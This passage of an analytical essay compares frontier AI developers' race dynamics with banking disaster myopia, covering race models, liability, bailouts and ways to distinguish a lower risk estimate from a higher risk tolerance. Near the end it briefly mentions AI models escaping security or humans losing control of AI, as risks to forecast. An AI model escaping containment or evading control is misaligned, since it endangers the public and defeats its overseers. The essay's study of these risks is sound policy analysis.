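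The table shows the model's results for a fierce race (μ = 2, e = 1) and a milder one (μ = 5, e = 0.5). When μ is higher, skill matters more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

| What each team knows | Fierce, 2 teams | Fierce, 5 teams | Milder, 2 teams | Milder, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
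| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows how capable anyone is, a team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one rival, so its carelessness is less likely to matter and it has less reason to be careful. When everyone's capability is public, the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams would be. The exception is the milder race in which teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams are careless there and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

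Information usually adds to the danger too, because a leader that can see a close rival has to cut its safety to stay ahead. But information can reduce the danger when skill matters little and enmity is low. With μ and e both at 0.5, for example, two teams face a 78 per cent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and 67 per cent if each also knows the other's.

A careful team in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race resembles a careful bank that loses customers to a myopic rival. But the bank can shrink, keep its equity and buy its ruined competitors after the crash, as Andrew Beal did, whereas a careful team that loses the AI race also suffers any disaster the winner causes. Patience is therefore worth much less than in banking, and competition should lower standards more easily.

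### What later models add

In the 2013 model, the race has a single finish line and each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers sell rival models for years and can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust in this way. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, they keep pace with safety research even without a law or an agreement. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

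Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced and by 5 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. Suppose also that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. Slowing down together is then better for both only if that risk exceeds 5 per cent. Each firm must also resist pulling ahead while the other waits.

If the true risk is 8 per cent but both firms come to believe it is 3 per cent, they will race even though they would do better to slow down together. Disaster myopia could therefore end restraint that had survived competition until then, even if it lowered the firms' risk estimates only moderately.

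Fudenberg and Koh also find that hiding new abilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but in the Armstrong model no firm can respond to a rival that cheats. AI developers now release models several times a year, which gives them chances to respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better. It supports letting outside evaluators see what companies have built but not released.

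Later writers disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop a race, mainly because they disagree about how much the loser would lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a danger may not stop a winner-take-all race, because a competitor who waits can expect little from second place. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead rival countries to a moratorium.

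In a simplified version of the 2026 model, two equally matched countries each have an even chance of winning if both pause or both race, and racing alone raises a country's chance to 60 per cent. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing against a paused rival is then worthwhile only if the loser forgoes more than 90 per cent of the prize. Against a rival that is already racing, the threshold drops to about 71 per cent. Between those two figures, a country would race only if its rival were already racing.

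The number of developers also matters in the newer work. University of Chicago Harris School (2026) describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on whether market structure leads developers to favour speed or safety. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This complicates Frazier's recommendation of more competition to prevent any AI company from becoming too big to fail. Having more companies might reduce the damage from any one bankruptcy but make a catastrophe more likely.

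*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the risk each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A monopolist could be impatient too, so removing competitors wouldn't remove all the haste.

Experimental evidence is still limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5, so after five rounds a player who always chose unsafe development would have moved 7.5 steps and one who always chose safe development 5. Unsafe development also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the game, and the player who was ahead at the end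 won a prize of 100.

In the game, falling behind drove players to develop less safely. The winner risked a setback that depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development, but the setback did not affect the loser. The game is therefore more like a bank that may ruin itself than a developer that may harm everyone.

### Who would bear the loss

The comparison holds in that the owners of a bank or an AI developer bear only part of the losses from a disaster, though their share may be much smaller in AI. The example bank's owners bear 8 of the 20 lost in the shock, or 40 per cent. If an AI developer worth $1 trillion caused $50 trillion of harm, its owners could lose at most 2 per cent of that amount. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes the general point that developers take most of the reward for success while a much larger population bears the harm from failure.

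The comparison holds less well for the worst outcomes. Limited liability protects a shareholder's other savings, but that would be no use to a shareholder killed in the catastrophe. Limited liability therefore better explains why a company might neglect a disaster that most people would survive, such as an engineered epidemic or a long failure of the electricity grid, than why its leaders would risk human extinction.

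Staff incentives differ too. A loan officer may collect a cash bonus years before the loans go bad. AI researchers often receive shares that they can keep only if they stay for a certain time. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up such shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, according to the Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?*. Shares give staff a reason to care about anything that could ruin the company, but they also make it expensive to resign in protest. Owning shares doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Prince kept nearly all of his Citigroup shares and still missed the danger in the bank's mortgage securities.

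The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that if an AI company stopped development, its employees would leave for competitors, its valuation would collapse and its investors would sue. This argument resembles Prince's defence of Citigroup and deserves some of the same suspicion, because every firm could use it as an excuse.

However, delay may well cost a developer more than a bank. A bank that stops lending for six weeks still collects interest on its old loans. AI models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear (Schneier on Security, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). If a model would have earned money for nine months before a rival replaced it, a six-week delay removes about 15 per cent of that time.

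The comparison is weakest on expected rescues. A government can lend to a bank or an AI company that has run out of money, but it can't undo an epidemic. Mehta notes that AI has no equivalent of the central bank that lends in a crisis. A developer that expected a bailout might borrow and build too much, but it would have no reason to expect protection from a catastrophe.

Governments may still protect the industry in other ways. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI. Officials who fear a crash may hesitate to order a pause, and they have more reason to hesitate as investment in AI grows. This resembles Farhi and Tirole's theory, in which banks are safer taking the same risks as one another because a government can't let them all fail. Howell (2026), in *Time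 is running out for the AI house of cards*, accuses AI companies of already using the "too big to fail" argument. Schneier on Security proposes that if they fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. That would keep the technology available, but investors could count on much less than they would get from a normal bailout.

### Whether anyone could learn from the failure

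After a bank crash, lenders become frightened, supervisors rewrite the rules, and the surviving banks lend again. Society survives to learn from the crash, though it may learn late and incompletely. Lawfare argues that if AI companies' own warnings are right, some AI harms would be irreversible and nobody could compensate the victims. It concludes that regulators have to act before a model reaches the public, because it could be too late by the time a court works out what went wrong.

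In banking, each crash corrects disaster myopia, at great expense. If people could not recover from the first major AI catastrophe, developers' estimates of the risk could fall without ever being corrected, unless smaller disasters came first. A cyberattack that cut off a city's power for a week, for example, would be terrible, but people could still change course afterward.

Bank rules are harder to apply to AI developers for the same reason. Spain based its provisions on losses over a whole credit cycle, which was still too little evidence. AI catastrophes have no such cycle to measure. Mehta instead proposes scoring each model by multiplying the computing power used to train it by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many people and systems it can reach. Developers would have to apply stricter controls to models with higher scores, and to all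 leading models when scores across the industry were rising quickly.

Both factors are measured relative to the most independent or most widely used model in the industry. If a rival releases a model that can act twice as independently as the previous leader, the older model's factor falls from 1 to 0.5 even though the model hasn't changed. Computing power is an absolute quantity, so the score would still partly reflect the danger. But an industry that measures each company against the most extreme one can loosen its standards without noticing, as banks did when holding less equity became normal.

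Mehta also acknowledges that nobody can audit a model's abilities the way an accountant audits a balance sheet, that AI advances in weeks or months whereas a credit cycle takes years, and that no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, but their price mainly reflects expected profits. Shareholders would lose the same amount in a catastrophe that cost twice the company's value as in one that cost 50 times its value, so the share price would barely reflect the difference even if investors were well informed.

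### The case against the comparison

Disaster myopia describes people who feared a disaster because they had lived through one, and then forgot. AI developers have never lived through an AI catastrophe. They fear one because of arguments about what future systems could do, and arguments don't fade the way memories do. The median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023.

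Many people in the AI industry also state the danger openly, whereas no group of bankers issued a comparable warning about mortgages in 2006. According to Howell, Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Joe Benton, another former employee, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Fudenberg and Koh add that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support developing tools for pacing advanced AI.

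There are also few leading AI developers. Banking models in which lenders unknowingly accept each other's rejected borrowers require many lenders and thousands of anonymous applicants, whereas three or four AI companies can watch one another and their leaders can meet. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of several rivals publicly agreed within days.

These are good reasons to reject the simplest version of the comparison, in which developers have forgotten the danger, but they are weaker against other versions. Having few competitors makes an agreement easier, yet in the fierce race modelled above, even two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 42 per cent chance of disaster. Leaders who describe a danger and continue anyway look much like Prince, who expected the music to stop. If that is the right parallel, competition explains more of their behaviour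 than myopia does.

Public statements may not reveal private beliefs either. The New Republic doubts that people who thought civilisation was a year or two from danger would respond so modestly. The warnings could be partly a sales pitch, or an attempt to win regulation that keeps out competitors. But Howell points out that a company hoping to sell shares at a valuation of over a trillion dollars would not normally frighten people about its own product. The warnings are probably sincere to some extent, but a person can believe in a danger and still give it little weight when deciding whether to release a particular model.

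The lack of a loss history doesn't rule out drift in AI developers' risk standards. In Thakor's theory of banking, a run of good results persuades everyone that bankers are skilful. Safe releases could likewise persuade developers that their safeguards work, when the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Staff could then become too confident about their own company's next model while still saying that advanced AI in general is very dangerous, so surveys about the long-run future wouldn't detect this overconfidence.

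### Telling a lower estimate from a higher tolerance

A bank that cuts the premium it charges for disaster risk may have lowered its estimate of the risk or raised its tolerance for it. The same is true of an AI developer that releases a model it would once have held back. An outsider can't tell which changed unless the company recorded both its risk estimate and its risk tolerance before it made the decision.

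*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a chance of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, even if they didn't believe the danger had shrunk. In that case, only their tolerance for risk would have changed. The table lists events that would help to distinguish greater tolerance for risk from a lower estimate of it.

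| What happens | If estimates have drifted down | If only tolerance has risen |
|---|---|---|
| The same staff rate the same danger every year | Their figure falls during a calm, without new evidence about safeguards | Their figure stays level while the company accepts weaker safeguards |
| The main rival slows down | The company still sees no need for stricter safeguards | The company tightens its safeguards |
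| A strict law binds every competitor | The company calls the law unnecessary | The company welcomes it, or at least complains less |
| A serious incident occurs | Ratings jump, even for dangers on which the incident is no evidence | Ratings change only as far as the evidence justifies |
| Nobody has yet seen a particular danger | The company stops paying for tests of it | The company keeps testing, but bad results no longer stop a release |

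A falling risk estimate does not by itself show disaster myopia, because better safeguards or sound reasoning about a calm period could also lower it. Staff also have to assess the same danger each time. For example, they could estimate the chance that a model with specified abilities escapes from a specified level of security. If they rate "our latest model" each year, the question changes with every release.

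Lobbying offers some evidence on the third row, since a company that loosens its standards only because of its rivals should want rules that bind them too. Prince at least asked regulators to restrain every bank. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that state legislator Alex Bores complained that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. But a company might also oppose a state law because the law is badly written or because the company wants a national one, so opposition is only weak evidence that it sees little danger.

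Smaller incidents are common enough to check forecasts against. If staff give each of 20 unrelated incidents a 10 per cent chance of happening within a year, about two should happen. If those forecasts are accurate, the chance of six or more is about 1 per cent, so that many would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Showing whether the overconfidence grows in quiet periods would take several years of such forecasts. The forecasts would also need to cover different kinds of danger, since staff who are good at predicting small escapes could still be ignoring the possibility of a large one.
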